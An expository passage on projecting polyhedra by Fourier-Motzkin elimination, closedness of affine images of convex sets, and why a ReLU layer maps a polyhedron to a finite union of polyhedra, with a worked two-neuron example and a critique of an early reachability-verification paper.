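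The double description method does this for cones by adding half-spaces one at a time. Suppose a cone has known generators and the next half-space is aᵀx ≤ 0. The method keeps the generators that satisfy this inequality and discards the rest. For each pair of generators r and r′ with aᵀr < 0 and aᵀr′ > 0, it adds the vector (aᵀr′)r − (aᵀr)r′, which lies on the boundary aᵀx = 0. For instance, (1, 0) and (0, 1) generate the quarter-plane, and cutting it with x₂ ≤ x₁ discards (0, 1) and adds (1, 1). The pairing resembles elimination and has the same drawback, that most of the new vectors are redundant. Only pairs that span a two-dimensional face of the cone are necessary, so an efficient implementation tests for this before adding a vector.

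### Machine-checked proofs

Both routes have computer-checked proofs. Allamigeon, Katz and Strub (2021), in *Formalizing the Face Lattice of Polyhedra*, use elimination in the proof assistant Coq. They implement the step that drops the first coordinate and prove that a point satisfies the new inequalities exactly when it is the projection of a point of the original polyhedron. They then build linear images by projecting the graph y = Ax. The convex hull of v₁, …, vₚ needs little extra proof, because it is the image of the set of non-negative weight vectors μ with sum 1 under the map μ ↦ Σμᵢvᵢ.

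*Linear Inequalities* (Bottesch, Reynaud and Thiemann, 2026) proves the cone theorem and the decomposition of a polyhedron into a polytope and a cone in Isabelle, another proof assistant. It also gives a bound, computed from the original inequalities, on the size of the numbers in the generators. The bound is meant for a solver that decides whether a system of inequalities has an integer solution, because it makes the solver's search finite.

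ReasBook, a library of textbook mathematics for the proof assistant Lean, includes Theorem 19.3 of Rockafellar's *Convex Analysis*, which states that linear images and preimages of polyhedra are polyhedra. The proof, in the file *Books.ConvexAnalysis_Rockafellar_1970.Chapters.Chap04.section19_part9*, first shows that the image is finitely generated and then that it is a polyhedron. The library's maintainers generated it with M2F, an AI system that translates textbooks into Lean and keeps an edit only if Lean's feedback confirms an improvement. *M2F* (Wang, Ma et al., 2026) reports producing 153,853 lines of Lean in about three weeks from 479 pages of mathematics, 140 of them on convex analysis.

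### How fast the list of inequalities can grow

If a system has p lower bounds on a variable, q upper bounds on it and r inequalities that don't involve it, eliminating the variable leaves pq + r inequalities. For a system of m ≥ 4 inequalities, this is at most m²/4, with the maximum when half are lower bounds and half are upper bounds. *Fourier-Motzkin Elimination* shows that this bound is reached for every even m ≥ 4.

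Repeating the step squares the number again and again. Khanna proves the upper bound

4(m/4)^(2^d)

for the number of inequalities after d eliminations without any clean-up, again for m ≥ 4. The exponent itself doubles with each step, so the bound is doubly exponential. For m = 12 it gives 36, then 324, then 26,244, then 172,186,884 after four eliminations.

The projection itself is never so complicated. Each inequality that elimination produces is a sum of original inequalities with non-negative weights, chosen so that the d eliminated variables cancel. The cancellation imposes d linear equations on the weights. If more than d + 1 weights are positive, the equations leave enough freedom to split the sum into two others that each use fewer original inequalities and together imply it. One can go on splitting until no sum uses more than d + 1 of them. At that stage, two sums that use the same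 set of original inequalities are multiples of each other, so there is at most one for each set. The projection therefore has a description with at most

C(m, 1) + C(m, 2) + … + C(m, d + 1)

inequalities, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. For twelve inequalities and four eliminations this comes to 1,585, against the 172 million above.

### Removing redundant inequalities

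An inequality is redundant if the others imply it. To test aᵀx ≤ β, we maximise aᵀx subject to the other inequalities, and delete the inequality if the maximum is at most β. This linear programme gives an exact answer. We must test the inequalities one at a time, because two identical ones each make the other redundant and deleting both could enlarge the set. Most of the computation time goes into solving one linear programme per inequality, each involving the whole current list.

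Jing and colleagues avoid linear programming and detect all redundant inequalities with matrix arithmetic. They prove a running time of roughly m^(5n/2) for n variables, ignoring factors that depend on n and on the length of the coefficients. This is singly exponential in n, which is much better than doubly exponential growth but still too slow when n is the width of a typical layer.

A cheaper test, due to Jean-Louis Imbert, keeps a record of which original inequalities went into each new one. In its simplest form, it deletes any inequality that descends from more than k + 1 originals after k eliminations. It misses many redundant inequalities, so it is tempting to run it first and finish each round with linear programming. Khanna shows that this can go wrong. Take the four inequalities

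w ≤ x, x ≤ −y, x ≥ y + z − w, x ≤ y + z − w

and eliminate x, then z. The correct projection is y + w ≤ 0. Eliminating x produces that inequality along with 2y + z − w ≤ 0 and 2w − y − z ≤ 0 (and 0 ≤ 0). The last two non-trivial inequalities add up to y + w ≤ 0, so linear programming deletes y + w ≤ 0 as redundant. Eliminating z then produces it again, but now it descends from four originals after two eliminations, and Imbert's test deletes it too. Nothing is left, and the program returns the whole plane. Each deletion follows its own rule, but Imbert's guarantee assumes that the inequality deleted earlier is still present. The remedy is to discard the records after every round of linear programming and treat the current list as the original one.

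The order of elimination can matter even more. The usual rule picks the variable that produces the fewest new inequalities, counting redundant ones. On Khanna's large instances, this was much slower than a random order. Khanna instead tries each remaining variable, removes the redundant inequalities from each result, and keeps the shortest list. On six random polytopes with 15 variables, 12 of them to eliminate, this was between 6 and 25 times as fast as a fixed order. In one case, the time fell from about fifteen hours to just over one. Part of the speedup came from running the trials in parallel on several processor cores, while the fixed order used only one. The polytopes started with between 44 and 56 inequalities and ended with between 5 and 14, so nearly all the computation went into the intermediate lists.

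### A projection with 2ⁿ facets

Clean-up cannot help when the projection itself needs many inequalities. Consider the set of points in n dimensions with

|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ| ≤ 1.

The set |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ| ≤ 1 is a square standing on a corner in the plane and an octahedron in three dimensions. Describing it without absolute values takes one inequality ±x₁ ± x₂ ± … ± xₙ ≤ 1 for every choice of signs, 2ⁿ in all. For n ≥ 2 and any choice of signs, the point whose coordinates are 1/(n − 1) with those signs violates the matching inequality, because the left side is n/(n − 1). The point satisfies every other inequality, because at least one sign differs and the left side is at most (n − 2)/(n − 1). So no inequality is redundant, and each defines a facet, a flat face of dimension n − 1. Any description of a full-dimensional polyhedron by linear inequalities in the same variables must include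 one for each facet, so this set needs all 2ⁿ.

Now add n variables t₁, …, tₙ and consider the polyhedron

xᵢ ≤ tᵢ and −xᵢ ≤ tᵢ for each i, and t₁ + … + tₙ ≤ 1.

The system has 2n + 1 inequalities. If (x, t) satisfies them, then |xᵢ| ≤ tᵢ for each i, and the absolute values add up to at most 1. Conversely, if the absolute values add up to at most 1, setting tᵢ = |xᵢ| satisfies the system. Dropping the tᵢ therefore gives exactly the set above. For n = 10, a polyhedron with 21 inequalities has a projection with 1,024 facets.

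Elimination reaches this number one variable at a time. Each tᵢ has two lower bounds, xᵢ and −xᵢ, so eliminating it doubles the number of inequalities derived from t₁ + … + tₙ ≤ 1. After k eliminations the system has 2(n − k) + 2ᵏ inequalities. For n = 10, the system starts with 21 inequalities and has 20, 20, 22 and 28 after the first four eliminations, then 260, 514 and 1,024 after the last three. No inequality is redundant at any step, so neither using linear programming to remove redundant inequalities nor eliminating the variables in a different order would shorten the final list.

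The same set has a short generator description, since it is the convex hull of the 2n points whose only non-zero coordinate is 1 or −1. The sizes are reversed for a cube, which in ten dimensions has 20 inequalities and 1,024 vertices. Neither description is small for every polyhedron, which is one reason to keep the extra variables and delay the projection when a computation allows it.

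## Closures and intersections under affine maps

An affine image of a polyhedron is closed, because it is a polyhedron. An affine image of a closed convex set may not be. The usual example is the region on and above one branch of a hyperbola,

C = {(x, y) : x > 0, xy ≥ 1}.

To see that C is convex, take two of its points, (x, y) and (x′, y′), and average them with weights t and 1 − t. The product of the two averaged coordinates is

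t²xy + (1 − t)²x′y′ + t(1 − t)(xy′ + x′y).

Both xy and x′y′ are at least 1, and xy′ + x′y is at least 2√(xy · x′y′) ≥ 2, so the product is at least t² + (1 − t)² + 2t(1 − t) = 1. C is also closed, despite the strict inequality in its definition, because a limit of points with xy ≥ 1 also satisfies xy ≥ 1, which rules out x = 0.

The projection of C onto the x-axis is the open half-line x > 0, because C contains the point (x, 1/x) for every x > 0 and no points with x ≤ 0. The half-line does not contain its limit point 0. The points (1/n, n) lie in C and their projections 1/n tend to 0, but the points themselves have no limit because their y-coordinates grow without bound. They go to infinity in the direction (0, 1), which is a recession direction of C, meaning that one can move any distance in that direction from any point of C without leaving C. The projection sends (0, 1) to zero, so the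 projected points can converge even though the original points do not.

Whether an image is closed depends on the map as well as the set. Ujvári (2005) uses the same region C in *On a closedness theorem*. Its projections onto both axes are not closed, but its projection onto a line of positive slope is. For the line y = x, the projection amounts to computing x + y, which is at least 2 on C and equals 2 at (1, 1), so the image is [2, ∞). More generally, the image of C under ax + by is a closed half-line ending at 2√(ab) or −2√(ab) if a and b have the same sign, and the whole real line if they have opposite signs. The image fails to be closed only when exactly one of a and b is zero.

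Linear maps rarely fail to send a closed convex set to a closed set. *Stability of closedness of closed convex sets under linear mappings* (2020) proves that, for any fixed closed convex set, the linear maps that send it to a closed set contain a dense open set of maps. The remaining maps form a σ-porous set, which has volume zero, so a map with randomly drawn coefficients would almost never fail. But dropping a coordinate sets its coefficient to exactly zero, and those are the maps that fail in the hyperbola example.

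### A condition for closed images

Theorem 9.1 of Rockafellar's *Convex Analysis*, which optpku restates in the documentation of a Lean version of the book, gives a sufficient condition for the linear image of a closed convex set to be closed. Let C be a non-empty closed convex set and A a linear map. Then A(C) is closed if, for every recession direction z of C that A sends to zero, −z is also a recession direction of C. In particular, A(C) is closed if the zero vector is the only recession direction of C that A sends to zero. The same conditions work for the affine map x ↦ Ax + b, since shifting a closed set by b leaves it closed.

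The proof of the particular case follows the escaping points. Let xₙ be points of C whose images Axₙ converge to y. If the xₙ stay bounded, some subsequence converges to a point x, which is in C because C is closed, and Ax = y. Otherwise, pass to a subsequence whose lengths |xₙ| tend to infinity and for which xₙ/|xₙ| converges to a vector z of length 1. For any point p of C and any t ≥ 0, the point

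(1 − t/|xₙ|)p + (t/|xₙ|)xₙ

lies between p and xₙ once |xₙ| exceeds t, so it is in C, and it converges to p + tz. Hence z is a recession direction. But Az is the limit of Axₙ/|xₙ|, which is zero because the Axₙ stay bounded, and this contradicts the assumption.

In the general case, A may also send to zero some directions in which C extends forever both ways. We can move each xₙ along those directions until it is perpendicular to all of them. The moved point is still in C and has the same image, so the argument above applies to the part of C perpendicular to those directions. For example, the strip −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 in the plane extends forever up and down, and its projection onto the x-axis is the closed interval [−1, 1].

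The condition is not necessary for the image to be closed. The region y ≥ x² has the recession direction (0, 1) but not (0, −1), so projecting it onto the x-axis violates the condition, yet the image is the whole axis, which is closed. For cones, *On the Closedness of the Linear Image of a Closed Convex Cone* (2006) gives simple necessary conditions that are also sufficient when the dual cone is "nice", a class that includes the polyhedral and semidefinite cones. The image of a closed convex cone is not always closed. For example, the set of (x, y, t) with x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and xy ≥ t² is a closed convex cone whose slice at t = 1 is the region C. Dropping y leaves the open half-plane x > 0 together with the point (0, 0). This image contains (1/n, 1) for every positive integer n but not the limit (0, 1), so it is not closed.

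### Why polyhedra and bounded sets need no condition

Polyhedra can also violate Rockafellar's condition, but their images are closed anyway. For example, the quarter-plane x ≥ 1, y ≥ 0 has the recession direction (0, 1), which the projection onto the x-axis sends to zero, but (0, −1) is not a recession direction. The image is the closed set [1, ∞). Theorem 19.3 of the same book, the main result of the previous section, covers every polyhedron and puts no condition on recession directions.

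The hyperbola shows what finiteness contributes. The region C is the intersection of the half-planes above its tangent lines,

x + a²y ≥ 2a, one for every a > 0.

Suppose we keep only finitely many of the tangent inequalities, together with x ≥ 0. Each tangent inequality bounds y from below and nothing bounds it from above, so eliminating y leaves x ≥ 0, and the projection includes 0. At x = 0, y only has to be at least the largest of the numbers 2/a, which exists because the list is finite. With all the tangents present, y would have to be at least 2/a for every positive a, which is impossible because 2/a grows without bound as a approaches 0.

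A bounded set has no non-zero recession directions. If it is also closed, it is compact, and its image under any continuous map is closed, because the bounded case of the proof above uses only the continuity of A. Therefore, when the inputs fill a polytope, the activations at every layer form a closed set for any continuous activation function.

### Images of intersections

Every finite set of tangents in the hyperbola example gives a polyhedron whose projection contains 0, but the intersection of all these polyhedra projects to a set without 0. Intersecting first and projecting afterwards gives a different answer from projecting first. With two polyhedra the difference can be larger. Their intersection is a polyhedron, and its image always satisfies

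f(P ∩ Q) ⊆ f(P) ∩ f(Q).

The intersection of the images can be much bigger than the image of the intersection. Let P be the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0) and Q the segment from (1, 1) to (3, 1). They do not meet, so the image of their intersection is empty. Their projections onto the x-axis are [0, 2] and [1, 3], which overlap in [1, 2].

This happens in the worked example even with a single neuron. The first pre-activation z₁ runs from −1 to 2 on the left edge of the square, where x₁ = −1, and from −3 to 0 on the right edge. Both edges produce the value −0.5, at (−1, 2/3) and (1, −2/3), though they have no point in common. So the fact that each edge can produce z₁ = −0.5 does not imply that some input lies on both.

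If f is one-to-one, the image of an intersection equals the intersection of the images, because each output comes from only one input. *Polyhedra and Polytopes* uses this to show that an invertible affine map sends a polyhedron to a polyhedron, since it sends each of the polyhedron's half-spaces to a half-space and the image is the intersection of these. This argument fails for maps that are not one-to-one. For example, g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ maps each of the four half-planes that define the unit square onto the whole real line, so the intersection of their images is the whole line, while the image of the square is [0, 2]. Elimination avoids this problem by combining inequalities before dropping a variable.

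### Moving an output condition to the input

A different identity always holds, for any function f and any sets P and Q:

f(P) ∩ Q = f(P ∩ f⁻¹(Q)).

If y is in f(P) ∩ Q, then y = f(x) for some x in P, and since f(x) is in Q, x is also in f⁻¹(Q). Conversely, if x is in P and f(x) is in Q, then f(x) is in both f(P) and Q. Because Q is a set of outputs, every x in P that maps to y satisfies the condition that f(x) is in Q. With the two edges, the same output came from different inputs, one on each edge.

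Suppose Q is a forbidden set of outputs. The output can enter it exactly when P ∩ f⁻¹(Q) is non-empty. For an affine map f(x) = Ax + b, with P given by Cx ≤ d and Q by Ey ≤ e, this means asking whether some x satisfies

Cx ≤ d and EAx ≤ e − Eb.

A linear programming solver can decide this without computing the image, and if the answer is yes, it returns an input that causes the violation. In *Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard*, Sälzer (2026) frames safety questions about networks that process graphs in the same way: "Is there any unwanted input that is accepted?"

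In the worked example, the inequalities of the image showed that the two pre-activations are never both above 0.5. The input conditions alone can show this too. For both pre-activations to be at least 0.6, the input must satisfy

x₁ + 1.5x₂ ≤ −1.1 and x₁ − 1.5x₂ ≤ −1.1,

together with the inequalities of the square. Adding the two gives 2x₁ ≤ −2.2, while the square requires −2x₁ ≤ 2, and the sum of these is 0 ≤ −0.2. No input works. The three multipliers (one for each neuron's condition and two for x₁ ≥ −1) are a short proof that anyone can check by hand. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 makes the system feasible, with (−1, 0) as its only solution.

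The answer is the same after the ReLU, because an output of at least 0.6 is positive and so equals its pre-activation. The preimage of a polyhedron under a ReLU layer is a finite union of polyhedra, so the general question can be answered by solving a finite list of feasibility problems.

### Strict and non-strict regions

Each of those problems concerns one activation pattern. A neuron is on if its pre-activation is at least zero and off if it is negative, so the inequalities that define a pattern's inputs can include both strict and non-strict ones. *ReLU Code Space* (2020) calls an intersection of finitely many open or closed half-spaces a polyhedral body, and notes that its closure is a polyhedron. Solvers and the theorems about polyhedra require non-strict inequalities. Does replacing every < with ≤ give the closure?

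Closure commutes with finite unions. A convergent sequence in S ∪ T has infinitely many terms in S or infinitely many in T, so its limit is in the closure of that set. This can fail for infinite unions. The intervals [1/n, 1] are closed, but their union is (0, 1], which is not closed. Closure does not always commute with intersections, even of two sets. The intervals (0, 1) and (1, 2) are disjoint, so the closure of their intersection is empty, but their closures share the point 1.

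The inequalities 0 < x < 1 and 1 < x < 2 have no common solution, but relaxing them by replacing each < with ≤ creates one, x = 1. If a system of linear inequalities does have a solution p, and q satisfies the relaxed system, then every point q + t(p − q) with 0 < t ≤ 1 satisfies the original system, and these points approach q as t tends to 0. So when the original region is non-empty, the relaxed system describes exactly its closure.

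In the worked example, the region where the first neuron is on and the second is off has z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ < 0, and it contains the corner (−1, −1). Relaxing z₂ < 0 to z₂ ≤ 0 adds the segment from (−1, −1/3) to (−0.5, 0), where z₂ = 0. By the convention above, these inputs belong to the region where both neurons are on. The second neuron outputs 0 when off and z₂ when on, and both are 0 on the segment, so the formula for the first region also gives the layer's correct outputs there.

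Vallin, Larsson and Larson (2023), in *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers*, separate the borders from the interiors by giving each neuron three states: positive, negative or zero. For a layer with d inputs, d neurons and an invertible weight matrix, this divides the input space into 3ᵈ disjoint sets. With two neurons, these are four open sectors, four rays and one point. In the worked example, the point is (−0.5, 0), where both pre-activations are zero. The closure of each set consists of the set itself and the lower-dimensional sets on its border. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues instead let the pieces overlap. They define a continuous piecewise linear function as one that is affine on each of finitely many closed polyhedra that cover the space. This definition does not need to assume continuity separately. If inputs converge to x, infinitely many of them lie in one of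 the polyhedra, which also contains x because it is closed, and two formulas that meet at a border must agree there.

Relaxing strict inequalities to non-strict ones can make an empty activation region non-empty. In the layer (max(0, x), max(0, −x)), both neurons would be off only if x < 0 and x > 0. The relaxed region is the point x = 0, with output (0, 0), which is the layer's actual output there. Relaxing the inequalities can therefore increase the count of activation regions, but it adds no false outputs when the activation function is continuous. It can add false outputs when the function is discontinuous. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when its input is at least 0 and outputs 0 otherwise, and the inputs fill [0, 1]. The neuron's only output is 1, but the relaxed "off" region is the point 0, where the formula for that region gives 0.

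Relaxing the condition on the output needs more care. If a property requires y₁ ≥ y₂, the forbidden set is y₂ > y₁, and relaxing it to y₂ ≥ y₁ would count ties as violations. One can instead maximise y₂ − y₁ over the closed region and check whether the maximum is positive.

### Finite unions of polyhedra

A finite union of polyhedra is closed, because each polyhedron is closed and closure commutes with finite unions. The union of two such sets is another one, and so is their intersection, since

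(P₁ ∪ … ∪ Pₖ) ∩ (Q₁ ∪ … ∪ Qₗ)

is the union of the kl polyhedra Pᵢ ∩ Qⱼ, some of which may be empty. Affine images and preimages are finite unions of polyhedra too, since one can take them piece by piece.

These operations can also describe the steps of a Turing machine. Sälzer encodes a configuration of the machine as three numbers, one for the tape on each side of the head and one for the state and current symbol. Pushing a symbol a onto one side is the affine map x ↦ (x + a)/b, for a fixed base b, and removing it is x ↦ bx − a. The pairs (configuration before, configuration after) that Sälzer allows for one step therefore form a finite union of polyhedra, Δ. Two steps lead from x to y when some z satisfies (x, z) ∈ Δ and (z, y) ∈ Δ. Intersecting these two conditions and projecting out z gives all such pairs (x, y), so they also form a finite union of polyhedra. The same holds for any fixed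 number of steps.

ReLU networks can also test membership in these sets. For a polyhedron with inequalities aᵢᵀx ≤ bᵢ, the sum of the terms max(0, aᵢᵀx − bᵢ) is zero exactly on the polyhedron. For a union of polyhedra, the smallest of these sums is zero on the union and positive everywhere else, and a ReLU network can compute it using min(s, t) = s − max(0, s − t).

Complements are the exception. A point is outside {x : Ax ≤ b} when it violates at least one inequality, so the complement is a union of open half-spaces. For example, the complement of [0, 1] is x < 0 or x > 1, which does not contain its limit points 0 and 1. The complement of a finite union of polyhedra is itself such a union only when the original set is empty or all of ℝⁿ, because no other subset of ℝⁿ is both open and closed. If strict inequalities are allowed, elimination still works (a combined inequality is strict if either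 of the inequalities it combines is strict). Finite unions of polyhedral bodies are therefore stable under all the operations above and under complements, though they need not be closed sets.

If a linear function g is bounded below on a non-empty finite union of polyhedra S, it attains its minimum at some point of S. This is because the image g(S) is a finite union of polyhedra in the real line and is therefore closed, and a non-empty closed set of numbers that is bounded below contains its greatest lower bound. The result can fail on other sets. On the hyperbola region C, x is bounded below by 0 but is never equal to 0. The result can also fail if the function is convex but not linear. On the quarter-plane x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, the convex function exp(−√(x₁x₂)), another of Rockafellar's examples in the optpku documentation, gets arbitrarily close to 0 without reaching it.

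The possible outputs of a ReLU classifier form a finite union of polyhedra if its inputs do. So if the margin y₁ − y₂ is positive for every input, it attains a smallest value, which is also positive, even when the input polyhedron is unbounded. The margin therefore cannot approach zero along any sequence of inputs. For example, the network max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x) is positive for every real x and has the minimum 1. A sigmoid output, like e⁻ˣ, is also positive for every real x but has no minimum.

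## The image of a ReLU layer: a finite union of polyhedra

In the argument about margins at the end of the last section, we assumed that a ReLU network maps a finite union of polyhedra to another finite union of polyhedra. The results on affine images prove this for the affine step of each layer. We still need to show it for the step z ↦ max(0, z), which acts on each coordinate separately.

### Two meanings of "projection"

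Papers often call ReLU a projection. This might suggest that the theorem on linear projections of polyhedra covers it, but these papers use the word in its other sense. ReLU is the nearest-point projection onto the non-negative orthant, the set of vectors with no negative coordinates. To check this, fix a vector z and look for the vector y ≥ 0 that minimises

(y₁ − z₁)² + … + (yₙ − zₙ)².

Each term contains only one coordinate of y, so we can minimise the terms one at a time. If zᵢ ≥ 0, the best choice is yᵢ = zᵢ. If zᵢ < 0, the closest allowed number is 0. The minimiser is therefore max(0, z). *A Proximal Block Coordinate Descent Algorithm for Deep Neural Network Training* (2018) describes ReLU this way.

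ReLU is also a proximity operator. The proximity operator of a convex function g sends a number t to the number s that minimises g(s) + ½(s − t)². If g is 0 for s ≥ 0 and infinite for s < 0, this operator is ReLU. *A Bregman Proximal Viewpoint on Neural Operators* (2026) gives the same example. According to *Deep Neural Network Structures Solving Variational Inequalities* (2018), the proximity operators on the real line are exactly the non-decreasing functions that never move two numbers further apart. ReLU therefore never increases the distance between two vectors of pre-activations, but it can reduce it to zero. In the worked example, the right-hand corners of the square have pre-activations (−3, 0) and (0, −3), and ReLU maps both to (0, 0).

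The nearest-point description also explains why ReLU is not affine. ReLU maps the whole space onto the orthant, which has a corner, while an affine map sends the whole space onto a flat set, such as a line or a plane.

For a given activation pattern, let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each neuron that is off. Then max(0, z) = Dz for every z with that pattern. Multiplying by D is a linear projection that replaces the "off" coordinates with zeros. With the first neuron on and the second off, D = diag(1, 0), which sends (2, −1) to (2, 0), as ReLU does. But the same D sends (2, 1) to (2, 0), whereas ReLU leaves (2, 1) unchanged. Each matrix is correct only for its own pattern, so we have to split the set of inputs by pattern before applying the matrices.

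### The theorem

Let X be a polyhedron and let f(x) = max(0, Wx + b) be a layer with n neurons. For each of the 2ⁿ activation patterns, let X_D be the set of points x in X for which every "on" neuron has a pre-activation of at least zero and every "off" neuron has one of at most zero. Liu and colleagues write these n conditions together as

(I − 2D)(Wx + b) ≤ 0,

because I − 2D is diagonal with −1 for each neuron that is on and 1 for each that is off.

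The set X_D is a polyhedron, possibly empty, because it adds n linear inequalities to those of X. On X_D, the layer is the affine map x ↦ D(Wx + b), so f(X_D) is also a polyhedron. Every x in X belongs to at least one X_D, so f(X) is the union of at most 2ⁿ polyhedra f(X_D). An input with a pre-activation of exactly zero belongs to more than one X_D, but the corresponding affine maps give the same output there.

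If X is a finite union of polyhedra, the same argument applies to each polyhedron. The output set of one layer is the input set of the next, so by induction the activations at every layer form a finite union of polyhedra. X need not be bounded. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family*, likewise find that exact analysis takes the same steps for unbounded inputs, although their software handles only bounded ones.

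We can also carry out the induction in the input space. Fix a pattern Dₖ for every layer k. On the inputs that have these patterns, the pre-activations of layer k are Ŵₖx + b̂ₖ, where Ŵ₁ = W₁, b̂₁ = b₁ and

Ŵₖ = WₖDₖ₋₁Ŵₖ₋₁, b̂ₖ = WₖDₖ₋₁b̂ₖ₋₁ + bₖ.

*ReLU Neural Networks, Polyhedral Decompositions, and Persistent Homology* (Liu, Cole and colleagues, 2023) uses these formulas to write every neuron's condition as a linear inequality in x. The network thus divides its input space into polyhedra and is affine on each. Unlike the layer-by-layer description, which keeps only the set of activations, this one records which inputs lead to which outputs.

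Programs often apply ReLU to one coordinate at a time. In Antal and colleagues' algorithm, the step for neuron j splits a set where zⱼ = 0, leaves the part with zⱼ ≥ 0 unchanged, and sets coordinate j to zero on the other part. *NNV* (2020) calls this operation stepReLU, and *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) runs it over every pixel of a set of images. After one step for each neuron, the result is the same union as when ReLU is applied to all coordinates at once. A step splits a piece only if zⱼ changes sign on it, so only unstable neurons, which are on for some of the inputs and off for others, can increase the number of pieces.

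### The worked example completed

The affine step of the worked layer maps the square to the parallelogram with corners (−3, 0), (0, −3), (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Applying ReLU to the first neuron leaves the part with z₁ ≥ 0 unchanged, which is the triangle with corners (0, 1), (2, −1) and (0, −3). In the rest of the parallelogram, z₂ ranges from −3 to 2, so setting z₁ to zero flattens it onto the vertical segment from (0, −3) to (0, 2).

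Now apply ReLU to the second coordinate. The part of the triangle above the horizontal axis stays and has corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The part below flattens onto the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0), the same segment that elimination gave earlier. The upper part of the vertical segment runs from (0, 0) to (0, 2) and stays, while the lower part shrinks to the origin. Each of the four patterns has contributed one piece:

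| First neuron | Second neuron | Corners of the input region | Share of the square | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | (−0.5, 0), (−1, −1/3), (−1, 1/3) | 1/24 | triangle u₁ ≥ 0, u₂ ≥ 0, u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1 |
| on | off | (−0.5, 0), (−1, −1/3), (−1, −1), (1, −1) | 7/24 | segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0) |
| off | on | (−0.5, 0), (−1, 1/3), (−1, 1), (1, 1) | 7/24 | segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2) |
| off | off | (−0.5, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) | 9/24 | the point (0, 0) |

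The image of the layer is the union of the triangle and the two segments, which stick out of the triangle along the axes from 1 to 2. The image has mixed dimension, since the triangle is two-dimensional and the protruding parts are one-dimensional. It is not convex, because it contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1).

The origin already lies in the union of the other three polyhedra, so three are enough. Two are too few because the points (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0.4, 0.4) all belong to the image, but the midpoint of any two of them lies outside it. A convex subset of the image can therefore contain at most one of these points.

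The triangle is the only part of the image with nonzero area, but less than 5 per cent of the square maps to it. An input drawn uniformly at random from the square has output (0, 0) with probability 3/8.

### An early algorithm and a missing matrix

In *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017), Xiang, Tran and Johnson turned the theorem into an algorithm that lists the polyhedra layer by layer. They tested it on a network with three inputs, seven hidden layers of seven neurons each and two outputs, with random weights and biases. The input set was the cube [−1, 1]³. The first layer produced 20 polyhedra and the last hidden layer produced 1,250. The output layer has no ReLU, so it left the number unchanged.

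The 49 neurons have 2⁴⁹ possible combinations of on and off, about 563 trillion, so almost all the combinations were empty. The computation took 1,238 seconds on a personal computer. Each piece can be processed independently, and running the algorithm in parallel on four cores reduced the time to 705 seconds.

The preprint's formula for mixed patterns, in which some neurons are on and others off, contains a mistake. The derivation gives the correct output Dz but then replaces it with z, so the printed set for a pattern is the piece of the parallelogram before the "off" coordinates become zero. In the worked example, the set for "first on, second off" would include (2, −1), the pre-activations at the corner (−1, −1) of the square. A ReLU layer cannot output this point because its second coordinate is negative.

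The formula also omits outputs that the layer produces. The true output at the corner (−1, −1) is (2, 0), which lies outside the parallelogram because 2 + 0 > 1. None of the printed sets contains it. Suppose outputs with u₁ ≥ 1.5 and u₂ ≥ 0 are unsafe. The printed formula has no outputs in this region, so a safety check based on it would pass the layer even though (2, 0) is unsafe.

*Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to neural networks that control other systems. One line of the proof includes the missing matrix, but the final theorem and the algorithm's formulas omit it again. Liu and colleagues give the correct version, which multiplies each piece by its own D.

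The mistake does not affect the claim that the output set is a finite union of polyhedra, since multiplying a polyhedron by D gives another polyhedron. Its effect on the numerical example is less clear. Xiang and colleagues computed 8,000 outputs directly, and all of them lay in the set that their program had found. Since the printed formula can miss true outputs, this is weak evidence that the program did set the "off" coordinates to zero. It is weak because many of the 1,250 polyhedra may overlap in the plane, so one could cover points missing from another.

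### How many patterns can occur

The first layer of that network can produce at most 64 pieces, even though its seven neurons have 2⁷ = 128 activation patterns. The points where a neuron's pre-activation is zero form a hyperplane, which is a plane when there are three inputs, and seven planes divide three-dimensional space into at most 64 regions. A neuron whose weights are all zero is constant and does not divide the space.

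To derive this number, let R(n, d) be the largest number of regions that n hyperplanes can cut from a d-dimensional space. Add the hyperplanes one at a time. The first n − 1 cut the last one into at most R(n − 1, d − 1) parts, and each part divides one existing region in two. Hence

R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1).

Since R(0, d) = 1 and R(n, 0) = 1, this gives

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d).

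For seven neurons and three inputs, the sum is 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64. The other 64 patterns can't occur because they would require an input to be on incompatible sides of the planes. For example, with a single input x and the neurons max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1), the second can't be on while the first is off, because x would have to be both at least 1 and at most 0.

If a layer has no more neurons than inputs, the sum equals 2ⁿ and every pattern can occur. The sum is much smaller than 2ⁿ when there are many more neurons than inputs. For 100 neurons and two inputs, 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, but there are at most 5,051 regions.

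A bounded input set can reduce the number further if it does not intersect some of the regions, which is how the cube can give 20 pieces instead of 64. The bound of 64 also applies to each polyhedron that enters a later layer of the same network, because affine maps never raise dimension. These polyhedra are therefore at most three-dimensional, even though they lie in a seven-dimensional space.

Liu, Cole and colleagues describe a search that finds the regions that occur without testing every pattern. It starts from the region containing a single input and removes the redundant inequalities. It then switches the neurons whose inequalities remain, one at a time, because crossing a facet normally changes only one neuron. Each switch leads to a neighbouring region, and the search continues until no new regions appear.

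Masden (2022) proves in *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* that two networks can have the same on and off patterns even though their regions fit together differently. Adding the third state from the last section, zero, removes this ambiguity. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) labels the regions in the same way. For almost all weights and biases, the dimension of a piece is the dimension of the input space minus the number of zeros in the piece's label.

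### Invertible weight matrices

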